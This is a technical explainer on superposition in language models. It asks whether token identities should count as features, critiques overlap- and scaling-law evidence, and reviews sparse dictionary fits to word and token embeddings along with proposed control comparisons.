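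The decoder recovers the identities by subtracting 9 from every token's score and setting negative values to zero. This leaves 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. By the strict definition, the identities are in non-linear superposition, with a packing degree of about 102, while the attributes are not in superposition. The model, its vectors and its predictions are the same in both columns.

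Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the trade-off behind this reversal using codes for coloured shapes in which each neuron is either on or off. One code, which Olah calls composition, has a separate neuron for each colour and each shape, and represents a green square by turning on two of them. Another, which he calls maximal superposition, gives each of 16 coloured shapes its own pattern across only four neurons. With d such neurons, a code can represent at most d features that combine freely, or exponentially many items if only one is present at a time.

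The ten-attribute table reaches both limits, with ten attributes that combine freely and 2¹⁰ token identities that never combine. The identities can be recovered only because they exclude one another. If a vector were the sum of two token vectors, all 512 pairs of opposite tokens would add up to zero, and the sum would not show which pair produced it.

Successful recovery doesn't show which list is right. Olah gives the example of a code with one neuron for every coloured shape. A linear probe could detect "red" perfectly by adding up the neurons for red shapes, but he doubts that this code has a "red" feature. Anyone claiming superposition should therefore state whether their list includes token identities.

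### Eight tokens and a hundred features

The opposite case is a model with fewer tokens than dimensions but many features in superposition. Suppose a language has eight tokens, the letters a to h, and the model has 16 dimensions. The token vectors can lie along eight perpendicular axes, so they don't have to overlap. But the next letter might depend on a hundred rare conditions, such as being inside brackets or following three identical letters. To predict well, the model may have to carry all these conditions in its 16-dimensional residual stream until a later layer uses them.

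A hundred directions in 16 dimensions can't all be perpendicular, and by the Welch bound the largest overlap between any two is at least 0.23. But if each direction represents one condition and at most one condition holds at a time, a linear map followed by a ReLU can still recover every condition exactly. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two of the directions, each of length 1. The decoder subtracts μ from the reading along each direction, divides by 1 − μ and sets negative values to zero. The output is then 1 for the active condition and 0 for all the others.

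Errors arise only when several conditions hold at the same position. If each of 100 conditions holds at one position in a thousand, independently of the others, two or more hold together at about 0.5 percent of positions. The packing degree can therefore be as high as 100/16, or about 6, even in a model whose vocabulary is smaller than its width.

This shows only that such an arrangement can exist. Training might drop the rarer conditions, as the toy model dropped its less important features. Only experiments on trained models with small vocabularies can show what happens in practice. The dispute over token identities makes no difference here, because m is far greater than 16 whether the list includes the eight identities (m = 108) or not (m = 100).

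## Deciding whether tokens may be counted as features

If each token's identity is a feature, GPT-2 small has at least 65 features per dimension, so some overlap is unavoidable. The strict definition of superposition then requires only that a decoder can recover the identities. Otherwise, if token identities are not features, the vocabulary size gives no information about the number of features.

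### The case for counting tokens

Token identities fit Nanda's definition of a feature. "This token is *the*" is a property of the input that recurs across texts, and the embedding lookup gives it its own vector in the residual stream.

Token identities are also very sparse, since exactly one holds at each position. A token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its frequency rank, so a token halfway down GPT-2's ranked vocabulary would occur about once in 290,000 positions. Liu and colleagues point out that a sentence has far fewer words than the vocabulary, so even a vector that had to record a whole sentence would hold few identities at once.

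Keeping the identities apart is also useful to the model. Under the same power law, the 768 most common tokens make up about 63 percent of text. A model that gave each of those its own perpendicular direction and ignored the rest would fail to recognise about 37 percent of the tokens it reads. Trained models do much better than that, so they must distinguish far more than 768 tokens in some way.

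Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower bound on "the true number of independent things in language". Facts, styles and grammatical relations are not tokens, so a full list of features would include these as well as the token identities.

The weak point of this argument is that V depends on the tokeniser. A byte-level tokeniser needs only 256 tokens, while Qwen3.5-4B's output matrix has 248,320 rows, and both vocabularies can encode the same English text. The number of independent things in English can't depend on that choice. V is a plausible lower bound only if most tokens correspond to separate things in the language, which is disputed.

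### A toy model with adjustable superposition

Liu and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to treat tokens as features. They wanted to explain neural scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. They suspected that part of the loss comes from fitting too many features into too few dimensions.

The toy model closely follows that of Elhage and colleagues, except that the features differ in how often they occur instead of in importance. On average, one feature is active per input. Most experiments used 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions.

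To control superposition, Liu and colleagues used weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

W_i ← W_i − ηγW_i

Here W_i is the direction of feature i, η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the decay. With a large positive γ, the directions of rarer features shrank almost to zero, and the model kept roughly the d most common features. For negative γ, the researchers replaced the shrinkage with a pull towards length 1, and all the features kept a direction. They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. The threshold hardly mattered, because nearly all lengths were close to 0 or 1.

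The loss depended on width in different ways with and without superposition:

- **Weak superposition:** the loss came from the features that the model dropped. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α − 1). Other frequency distributions do not give a power law.
- **Strong superposition:** the loss fell roughly as 1/d for very different frequency distributions. In larger runs with 10,240 features, the fitted exponent was 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline.

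The loss follows a 1/d law because interference adds squared overlaps to it, and these average about 1/d for evenly spread directions. When the frequencies fell very steeply, common features had smaller overlaps than rare ones, and the exponent rose towards 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their account rests on simulations and approximate arguments rather than a mathematical solution of the model.

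### Tokens as features in four model families

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues used a "naive mapping" that treats each token as one atomic feature, so the number of features m equals the vocabulary size V. They examined the output matrices of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

They take their criterion for superposition from the toy model, where a feature is represented if its vector is not zero. Every token in these models had a nonzero row, and there were far more tokens (V) than dimensions (d), so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The mean-square overlap between rows roughly followed 1/d, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

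They also measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C / d^a + L_0

with the same C and a for all models and a separate L_0 for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on width. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values lie about twice their stated uncertainty below 1.

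Within the toy model, this result favours strong superposition over weak. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies have an α close to 1, so a model that kept only the d most common tokens would have an exponent near 0.

A non-zero row is a less informative criterion in a language model than in the toy model. In the toy model, training shrinks the direction of a dropped feature towards zero, so a non-zero direction is a sign that the model kept the feature. In a language model's output matrix, a token with a row of zeros would still get a score of 0, which could be higher than the scores of other tokens, so making a token unlikely requires a non-zero row. Training also pushes the row of a token that never occurs away from the final vectors, so that row can be long even though the model has learned only that the token is unlikely.

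A table of random numbers also meets the criterion, so when V is far larger than d, meeting it shows almost nothing beyond vocabulary overcompleteness. Token identities may still be in superposition, since models can tell nearly all tokens apart. But that conclusion depends on counting token identities as features, and the lengths of the rows are not evidence for doing so.

### Why the overlap would be near 1/width anyway

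Isotropic vectors have a mean-square overlap close to 1/d when V is much larger than d, and so do random directions. Mean-square overlap will therefore follow 1/d as width changes in any series of models whose token vectors are evenly spread, whatever the vectors represent.

Suppose, for example, that each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is randomly assigned +1 (yes) or −1 (no) for each of 768 attributes, and that each attribute has its own dimension. Then m equals d and no attributes are in superposition, but the mean-square overlap between tokens is still about 1/768. Tables with 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 attributes, matching the widths of the larger GPT-2 models, would also follow the 1/d curve. The ten-attribute table described earlier is a smaller example.

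A researcher could not tell from this curve alone whether the models packed 50,257 separate identities into each space or gave each shared attribute its own dimension.

Even among known features, the mean-square overlap hardly depends on how many the model represents. *Emergent phases of superposition* uses the Welch formula in its theory of the toy model, replacing V with the number of represented features. In 100 dimensions, the formula gives a mean-square overlap of 0.0095 for 2,000 features and 0.0099 for 10,000.

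Liu and colleagues also appear not to have centred the rows by subtracting the average row. The procedure in their appendix only divides each row by its length and averages over all pairs, so any offset shared by all tokens adds to the result. A mean overlap of 0.1 implies a mean-square overlap of at least 0.01, which is about 41 times 1/d at a width of 4,096. Offsets can also be smaller in larger models, which would make the overlap fall with width for a reason unrelated to the number of features. Repeating the measurement with centred rows would show how much of the trend and the noise comes from offsets.

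The spread of the overlaps could be more informative than their average. In the toy model, the features with the longest directions usually had overlaps closer to equal than those of random directions, especially when all features were about equally common. A similar result for token vectors would be evidence that training spaces them apart. It would not show whether the model treats each token as a separate feature, because training could also space out combinations of attributes.

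### Other explanations for the loss

The loss exponent is separate evidence, because evenly spread token vectors do not by themselves determine how well a model predicts. Liu and colleagues connect the two with an approximate argument:

1. Assume that the final vector h has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token, u_i. That token's score is then the length of its row, s.
2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, or log(1 + Σ_j exp(u_j · h − s)), where the sum covers all other tokens.
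3. If every u_j · h is small, each exponential can be approximated by a constant, a term proportional to u_j · h and a term proportional to its square.
4. Assume that the sum of the u_j · h depends on the language and not on the width. The part of the loss that changes with width is then about ½ e^(−s) Σ_j (u_j · h)², which is proportional to the mean-square overlap and so to 1/d.

This calculation uses only the token vectors, so it gives the same result for the table of random attributes. If the argument is right, crowding among the token vectors at the output makes predictions worse. That would be an important fact about width, but it would hold whether the vectors represent separate identities or combinations of attributes.

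Loss can also fall as 1/d for other reasons. In some theories, a wider network averages over more noisy parts that do the same job, so the variance of its error falls as 1/d, just as it does when averaging independent measurements. Liu and colleagues cite this work but consider it less relevant to language models, because it applies to networks with more parameters than the task requires.

The number of parameters may also explain the exponent. Wider models usually have more layers, and in the Chinchilla models the parameter count grows as d^2.52, where d is the width. The part of their loss that depends on size is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.35. Liu and colleagues obtained their Chinchilla figure of 0.88 by multiplying 2.52 by 0.35. A loss that depended only on the number of parameters would therefore have the same exponent.

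*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) uses the earlier finding that, for a fixed number of parameters, a transformer's loss depends only weakly on its shape. It compares two models with the same number of parameters and nearly the same loss, one with twice the width and a quarter of the layers of the other. If the token vectors are isotropic, the wider model has half the mean-square overlap, so under the overlap account its loss should be clearly lower.

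Liu and colleagues treat the loss as the sum of a part that depends on width and a part that depends on depth, so they could reply that the wider model may lose as much from having fewer layers as it gains from having more dimensions. Training models that differ in width but not in depth would be a better test. Godey and Artzi came closer to such a test by varying only the rank of the output layer, though this changed the training signal as well as the predictions the model could make.

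Even in the toy model, the 1/d law holds only above a critical width. *Emergent phases of superposition* finds that narrower models leave some features out and that their loss depends only weakly on width. The critical width grows roughly as k log(m/k), where m is the total number of features and k is the average number active at once. For 50,257 token identities with one active at a time, this is about 11, far below the width of any real language model. For a million features with 100 active at a time, it is about 920, more than the width of GPT-2 small. These figures are rough because the formula omits a constant factor and assumes that many features are active. Still, they show that the predicted scaling law depends on which features are counted.

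In their survey, Shi and colleagues similarly accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix, but not that they show why loss falls with width across the whole network. The analysis did not measure intermediate layers, and the toy model's prediction has not been proved for trained language models. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or feature statistics. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that this kind of overlap analysis describes a single bottleneck with tied weights, not how a deep model's output responds to its input.

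### Shared attributes, phrases and senses

The argument against counting tokens as features is that token boundaries often don't match the boundaries between the things a model represents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give examples of several kinds of mismatch in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, so their features are not features of an embedding matrix, but the same mismatches can arise with tokens.

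- **Many tokens can share one feature.** The dictionaries contained a feature for the opening letter "a", along with separate features for openings such as "ab" and "ap". A vocabulary has thousands of tokens that begin with "a".
- **One feature can require several tokens.** One dictionary had a feature for John Coltrane, below broader features for jazz and music. Neither "John" nor "Coltrane" alone identifies the musician with certainty, and a tokeniser may split the surname further.
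- **One token can have several senses.** In a dictionary with 4,096 atoms, a single atom responded to the word "transform", mathematical transformations and the Transformers franchise. A dictionary with 131,072 atoms had separate atoms for these meanings.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2018 proof by Arora and others that, under a simplified model of text, the word vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is. The vector for "bank" would then mix a financial direction and a river direction, and counting it as one feature would miss both.

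None of these examples rules out token identities as additional features. A model could represent "plural", "begins with a capital" and "this token is *Cats*" all at once. But a separate identity feature would be redundant if the token's attributes already determine which token it is.

A model may need to distinguish tokens that share every attribute relevant to grammar and topic. For example, a model summarising a news story that contains two rare surnames has to copy the right one. But each surname doesn't need its own direction, because a short arbitrary code like the 16-digit one described earlier would tell them apart. The need to distinguish V tokens is therefore a reason to expect V different vectors, but not V features.

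To show that a token's identity is a feature, researchers would have to find a component of its vector that shared attributes do not explain, and then show that later layers use that component as a unit.

### A criterion for atomic features

Peng and colleagues propose a way to decide which features are basic. They assume the vector for each text is a sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m, each multiplied by a positive strength. They also require the directions to be different enough that no two combinations of up to k features produce the same vector.

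They then prove that, if the texts combine the features in enough different ways, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions and reproduces every vector exactly can use fewer features per text, and any such dictionary with fewer than m features in total must use at least 2k of them for some text. They call the features in this unique dictionary atomic.

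Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" would save space in a very small vocabulary. But to describe a tree alone, the person would need that word and another one meaning "without the sidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks also appear separately, having one word for each is more efficient.

This criterion can count the tokens in an embedding matrix as features for a trivial reason. Take a dictionary with one atom per token, so that m equals V and k equals 1. If no two token vectors lie on the same line through the origin, this dictionary meets all the conditions, and by the theorem the tokens are the atomic features. The result means only that a dictionary with fewer than V atoms can't describe all V tokens with one atom each.

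Shared attributes can't qualify as features of an embedding matrix under this criterion. When k is 2 or more, the theorem requires so many different mixtures of every set of k features that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces could contain them all. An embedding matrix has only V vectors, which always fit on V lines. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a dictionary of attributes for the matrix, but this isn't evidence against the attributes. The criterion is better suited to the residual stream, where different contexts produce a practically unlimited supply of vectors. Token identities would be one group of candidate features there, alongside features of the context.

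Peng and colleagues also derived predictions that researchers can test without knowing the true features. If atomic features exist, larger sparse dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, counting two atoms as a match if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7.

- **Across sizes:** about 70 percent of the atoms in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.
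- **Across training data:** dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their atoms. The control was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. It shared at most 15 percent, and typically about 1 percent.
- **Across levels of detail:** the largest dictionaries were the best at recovering both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them.

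The result across sizes is weak evidence by itself. Principal component analysis would pass the same test perfectly, because a longer list of components from the same data always contains the shorter one. The comparison across training data is more informative because it distinguishes the two methods.

The third result addresses a common objection to atomic features, that broad features seem to break up as dictionaries grow. With 512 atoms, the feature for the opening letter "a" detected at least 88 percent of the examples in each of four subgroups, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, it still detected all the "ah" examples but only 24 to 39 percent of the others. With 131,072 atoms, it again detected at least 93 percent in every subgroup. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many atoms per text as the largest did, so too strict a limit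 on k may have caused it.

These tests used two text-embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step. The same tests could help settle whether tokens count as features. If atoms that respond to a single token kept reappearing across dictionary sizes and training data, that would support counting token identities as features. If most of the stable atoms were shared by many tokens, that would support counting attributes as features. For token vectors, the dictionaries would need fewer than V atoms, because with V atoms, one atom per token is always a solution.

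### Name the features before counting them

A claim of superposition should name its features before it gives a number for them. It should say which properties are on the list, which matrix or layer represents them and how many can be active at once. For GPT-2 small, the choice of list determines whether the vocabulary size is relevant at all:

| Features on the list | Number of features, m | Active at one position | Does V > d imply m > d? |
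|---|---|---|---|
| Token identities | 50,257 | 1 | Yes |
| Token identities and properties of the context | More than 50,257 | 1 identity and an unknown number of others | Yes |
| Attributes shared by tokens | Unknown | Several | No |
| Word senses and phrases | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Stated in terms of tokens, Liu and colleagues' claim is that the output matrix's rows for V token identities, one of which is correct at each position, have a mean-square overlap of roughly 1/d. The shorter statement "Language models are in strong superposition" doesn't specify that the features are token identities. A reader who thinks of features as attributes would take it as a claim about attributes, which these overlaps cannot test.

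## Fitting a sparse dictionary to the token vectors

Sparse coding can help identify the attributes that tokens share, which overlaps between their vectors don't reveal. It produces a candidate dictionary of vectors, called atoms, such that each token vector is roughly the sum of a few atoms. If each atom helped to describe many tokens, this would be direct evidence that token vectors are sums of shared features. The features would outnumber the d dimensions only if no dictionary of d or fewer atoms described the tokens equally well.

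### The objective and the procedure

Let x_i be the vector of token i after centring, a_j the direction of atom j, and c_ij the strength of atom j in token i. Sparse coding chooses the atoms and strengths that minimise

Σ_i |x_i − Σ_j c_ij a_j|² + λ Σ_i Σ_j |c_ij|

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt vectors, and the second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active atoms and a larger error. Every atom has length 1, since otherwise long atoms with tiny strengths would avoid the penalty. Many researchers also rule out negative strengths. Another version replaces the penalty with a limit of k active atoms per token.

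Algorithms usually alternate between improving the strengths with the atoms fixed and improving the atoms with the strengths fixed. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) uses a greedy rule for the strengths. The rule takes the atom with the largest dot product with the token vector, sets its strength to that dot product minus λ/2, and subtracts the atom times that strength from the vector. It repeats this on the remainder until the next strength would not be positive. If a token is 2 units of "plural" plus 1 unit of a perpendicular "animal" direction and λ is 0.2, the rule finds strengths of 1.9 and 0.9.

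A full study has six steps:

1. Choose the input, output or tied table and centre it. Without centring, some atoms will represent the shared offset and be active in nearly every token.
2. Choose the number of atoms, m, and either λ or k.
3. Fit the dictionary several times from different random starts.
4. Count the active atoms per token and compute the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared length of the centred vectors. Long vectors dominate this figure, so check the error for individual tokens too.
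5. For each atom, list the tokens in which it is strongest and see whether they have anything in common.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on control tables.

### Why the senses of a word should add up

Sparse coding was used on word vectors before it was used on transformers. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) gave a theoretical reason to expect it to work. Shi and colleagues describe this proof about ambiguous words in their survey.

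The theory assumes that each point in a text has a topic, represented by a vector c. The probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector, so words whose vectors point in the topic's direction are more likely. Under this model, Arora and colleagues prove that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear map applied to the average of its contexts. This average is taken first over the word vectors in each short window of text containing the word, then over all such windows.

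The result for ambiguous words follows quickly. Suppose that "tie" means the article of clothing in 70 percent of its occurrences and a drawn match in the other 30 percent:

1. The average context of "tie" is 0.7 times the average context of the clothing sense plus 0.3 times that of the sporting sense.
2. A linear map preserves weighted sums, so the same weights apply after the map.
3. The vector of "tie" is therefore approximately 0.7 times the vector that the clothing sense would have as a separate word, plus 0.3 times the vector of the sporting sense.

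Arora and colleagues tested the linear map by fitting it on two thirds of the words and predicting the vectors of the rest. The predictions had an average overlap of 0.94 to 0.96 with the true vectors, compared with about 0.58 for the average contexts without the map.

To test the sum itself, they created ambiguous words by replacing both words of a random pair with one made-up word throughout the text. They then trained a vector for each made-up word and compared it with the weighted sum that the theory predicts. With ten pairs, the overlap was about 0.9 for two kinds of word vector, and it was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, or about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

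For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The overlap between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. In 300 dimensions, a random vector would have an overlap of only about 0.1 with the closest combination of three others. A stricter comparison would use the senses of a different word, because word vectors have much in common with one another.

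The theory does not specify the number of topics. A language with 100 topics would satisfy it in 300 dimensions without superposition as defined here. Arora and colleagues write of senses in "linear superposition", but they mean that the vectors are added together, as in Smolensky's definition.

### Two thousand atoms in 300 dimensions

To find the senses without labelled examples, Arora and colleagues fitted a dictionary to 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They got the best results with about m = 2,000 atoms, nearly seven per dimension, and at most k = 5 active atoms per word. Their vocabulary had roughly 67,000 words, so each atom contributed to about 170 words on average.

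A larger k mostly added noise. The squared strengths of a word's atoms add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so if a word has many atoms, some have very small strengths that are hard to distinguish from error. For the same reason, the method is likely to miss rare senses, which have small weights.

The five atoms for "tie" had these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
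- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first four are plausible. The last is probably a mistake. Arora and colleagues say this often happens with the last atom or two. About 100 of the 2,000 atoms seemed to have no meaning. Most strengths were positive even when the algorithm allowed negative ones, as expected if each strength reflects how often a word occurs in a topic.

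They also tested the algorithm with a "police lineup". For each of 200 ambiguous words, it received 20 lists of related words and had to pick the ones that matched the word's real senses. When it picked four lists, 65 percent of its picks were right and it found 75 percent of the real senses, about as well as non-native speakers of English. But it scored the lists using both the atoms and the original word vector, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses listed in a dictionary, so the result does not measure the atoms alone.

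Arora and colleagues supported their choice of 2,000 atoms by running the algorithm several times from different random starts. Many atoms in one run very closely matched atoms in another, and merging two runs and removing the duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. This agreement between runs is better evidence for m > d than a single fit, although tight clusters of words would also produce atoms that recur from run to run.

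### Are the atoms easier to interpret?

Faruqui and others had already applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015. In their test, as Klindt and colleagues describe it, people saw words that scored highly on one dimension, plus an intruder they had to find. People succeeded 57 percent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 percent with the sparse ones. But the original dimensions are an easy standard to beat, because little in training pushes meanings to line up with individual entries of a vector. Rotating the vectors can also make their dimensions easier to interpret, without adding any directions beyond the original d.

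Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, fitted dictionaries to several kinds of 300-dimensional word vectors and could name more than 90 percent of the atoms. Some of the atoms they couldn't name grouped words by frequency. The vector for "apple" combined atoms for technology, fruit, dessert and living things. When they added the "female" atom to the vector for "king", the nearest word was "queen", and adding "vehicle" to "hospital" gave "ambulance". These edits are stronger evidence than the names, since they test whether a direction has the same effect on words outside the list used to name it.

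### Token embeddings in transformers

Most of the later work in Klindt and colleagues' overview fits dictionaries to the context-dependent vectors inside a transformer's layers. Deng and colleagues also studied the token embeddings. They used several small versions of BERT (a Google model that predicts missing words), three models trained on simple stories (TinyStories), and models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-2 families. They centred each embedding table and fitted a dictionary of 8d atoms, which would be 6,144 for GPT-2 small.

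Counting the non-zero strengths proved unreliable, so they used a weighted count, the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. Strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 count as two atoms. Their main measure, normalised loss, also penalises the part of the vector that the atoms fail to rebuild.

They first checked these measures on artificial data with known features, namely sparse sums of 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions. Both measures were close to the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also separated the sparse data from three other kinds:

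- Gaussian data, which consist of random numbers with no preferred direction
- data with a few extremely long vectors
- vectors whose entries are all randomly +1 or −1

The last kind resembles the table of random yes-or-no attributes described earlier, in which each attribute has its own dimension. A poor fit is therefore evidence only against sparse features, not against features in general. Even sparse features can go undetected, since sums of a very large number of possible features start to look Gaussian, as Deng and colleagues warn.

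The dictionaries explained over 90 percent of the variance in every model's real token embeddings. The normalised loss was much lower than for Gaussian data and within the range where the measure had been accurate. This loss rose with model width, but more slowly than the width did.

Some of the atoms were also interpretable. In GPT-2, the three strongest atoms for "season" were active in words for television episodes, seasons of the year, and lengths of time, respectively. The tokens closest to "season" by overlap mixed all these meanings with sports terms and garbled text.

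Deng and colleagues then ran four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia and fitted dictionaries to the vectors in every layer. Each dictionary had 16d atoms and explained at least 98 percent of the variance. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. The number of active atoms rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more high-level features and that the last layers keep only what the model needs for its prediction.

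A set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the average number of active atoms rises from 5 in the first layer to 70 in the ninth dictionary, then drops in the last two layers.

### One atom per token

An embedding matrix is a very small dataset for this method because it has only V vectors to fit. In *jake mendel's shortform*, a series of forum posts, Mendel says that sparse autoencoders do well on the embedding, but that the task is easier than in other layers because the dataset is "deceptively small". He also points out that the rows of the matrix already form one sparse dictionary.

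With m = V, the best dictionary for any value of λ has one atom per token. Every atom has length 1, so the strengths that rebuild a vector must add up to at least the vector's length. A single atom pointing in the token vector's direction reaches this minimum, and no other combination of atoms gives a smaller sum of error and penalty. If k is limited instead, the fit is perfect even with k = 1, as it would be for a random table.

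The problem begins before m reaches V, because a dictionary can give some tokens their own atoms and let the other tokens share the remaining atoms. This could explain part of the difference between layers in GPT-2 small, where the dictionaries have about 25,000 atoms each. Under the 1/r frequency law used earlier, the 25,000 most common tokens make up about 94 percent of text. Near the start of the network, the residual stream still holds little beyond the current token, so a dictionary there could use very few active atoms by storing whole tokens.

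Having V atoms need not be a problem when the dataset has many more than V vectors. *VASAE* uses as many atoms as there are tokens, and its training encourages the atoms to align with token vectors so that they can be named after tokens. But it fits the atoms to residual stream vectors, which can far outnumber the tokens.

### What a Gaussian control leaves out

Deng and colleagues compared the token embeddings with a standard Gaussian distribution, which spreads evenly over all dimensions. Trained embeddings are usually spread unevenly, which is enough to make a dictionary fit them better.

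A rough calculation shows how much variance a sparse dictionary can explain when the token vectors have no features and the atoms are random rather than learned. With 6,144 atoms in random directions and a table of Gaussian vectors spread over 768 dimensions, greedily picking 20 atoms for each token, with strengths of either sign, explains about a quarter of the variance. If the vectors vary in only 100 of the 768 dimensions and the atoms lie in those dimensions too, 20 atoms explain more than 90 percent.

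The dictionaries' success in explaining over 90 percent of the variance could therefore come partly from uneven spread. A better control has the same covariance as the trained table, meaning that it varies by the same amount in every direction. To make one:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred token vectors.
2. Find its square root, the symmetric matrix that gives the covariance matrix when multiplied by itself.
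3. Multiply a table of Gaussian random numbers, with V rows and d columns, by that square root.

One control is a table with nearly the same singular values as the trained table but no clusters. A good control for clusters divides the tokens into a few dozen large groups and replaces each group's vectors with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean and covariance. If a dictionary fits the real table better than both controls, neither uneven spread across directions nor broad clusters can explain the difference, but small clusters still could. For example, the spellings "run", "Run" and ".run" have similar vectors, and one atom could describe much of what they share without representing an attribute that any other word has.

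### The analyst chooses m

A successful fit with 6,144 atoms does not show that GPT-2 has 6,144 features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that m, the number of atoms, is "chosen to be larger" than d. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) defines an atom as part of a learned dictionary and a feature as a true but unknown property of the data. A smaller m is also possible. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Yun and others applied a dictionary that was not overcomplete to transformers in 2021.

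The penalty can even favour extra atoms where there are no extra features. Suppose a token has two features with perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Representing the token with two separate atoms takes a total strength of 2. A single atom pointing halfway between the two directions takes a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. For a token with three such features, using a single combined atom reduces the total from 3 to about 1.73.

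In the artificial table described earlier, every token is the sum of three features from 500 perpendicular directions. A dictionary of 500 atoms describes the table perfectly, but with 6,144 atoms the algorithm can lower the penalty by adding atoms for common pairs and triples of features. The analyst would then report eight atoms per dimension for a table with fewer features than dimensions.

Near-duplicate atoms also inflate the count. Zhang and colleagues found that several atoms could have similar meanings and tended to be active together, so they grouped these atoms before interpreting them. Anyone who estimates m from the number of atoms should at least merge duplicates first, as Arora and colleagues did.

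The atoms don't have to be learned. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) built a dictionary for 300-dimensional word vectors mostly from the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, with 11 more atoms for grammatical properties such as "noun" and "past tense". In one example, "carbon" was 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil" plus smaller terms. The error was only slightly higher than with learned atoms. Two quite different dictionaries can therefore fit about equally well, so a small error doesn't show which of them, if either, contains the model's own features.

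### Comparing descriptions that cost the same

More atoms, or more active atoms per token, usually reduce the error, so a fair comparison holds the total amount of information constant. One way to measure that amount is to count the numbers needed to store each description.

For GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 6,144 atoms with 768 entries each contains about 4.72 million numbers. With 20 active atoms per token, each token also needs 20 strengths and 20 labels identifying those atoms, which adds about 2.01 million numbers over the whole vocabulary. The total is 6.73 million, compared with 38.6 million for the full table.

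The natural comparison is a low-rank approximation, which stores r directions shared by all tokens and a strength for each token along each direction. This takes r(V + d) numbers, or 6.74 million with r = 132. Storing the labels at 13 bits each instead of 32 makes the dictionary smaller, and a low-rank approximation of the same size then has a rank of about 120.

Two more descriptions of the same total size test other explanations. One uses 8,630 atoms but allows only one per token, which amounts to clustering the tokens. The other uses only 768 atoms, the same as the number of dimensions, but allows 61 per token. The last column of the table estimates how much variance each description would explain in a featureless Gaussian embedding table with the same shape as GPT-2 small's, measured on tokens not used to fit the atoms.

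| Description | Active per token | Numbers stored | Variance explained without features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 atoms | 20 | 6.73 million | About 25% |
| Rank-132 approximation | 132 | 6.74 million | 17% |
| 8,630 atoms | 1 | 6.73 million | 2% |
| 768 perpendicular atoms | 61 | 6.72 million | 38% |

The large dictionary beats the low-rank approximation even on random vectors, so beating it doesn't show that a table has features. The large dictionary does worse than the 768 perpendicular atoms, a method that keeps only the 61 largest of each token's 768 entries, because choosing 61 entries out of 768 captures more of a random vector than choosing 20 directions out of 6,144.

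The same four descriptions would give very different results for tables with real features. If each token were the sum of three features from 5,000 random directions, a successful fit with 6,144 atoms would explain all the variance, and 768 atoms would do far worse. If the features came from 500 perpendicular directions, 768 atoms would also explain everything. Comparing the fits with 6,144 and 768 atoms therefore gives the most direct evidence on whether m exceeds d. The low-rank approximation tests for uneven spread, and the single-atom dictionary tests for clusters.

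The published results for GPT-2 don't settle this comparison, because it depends on the raw count of active atoms and Deng and colleagues give only a weighted count for the embeddings. The raw count can be much higher. In their artificial data, where strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it was about twice the weighted count.

### Held-out tokens and repeat fits

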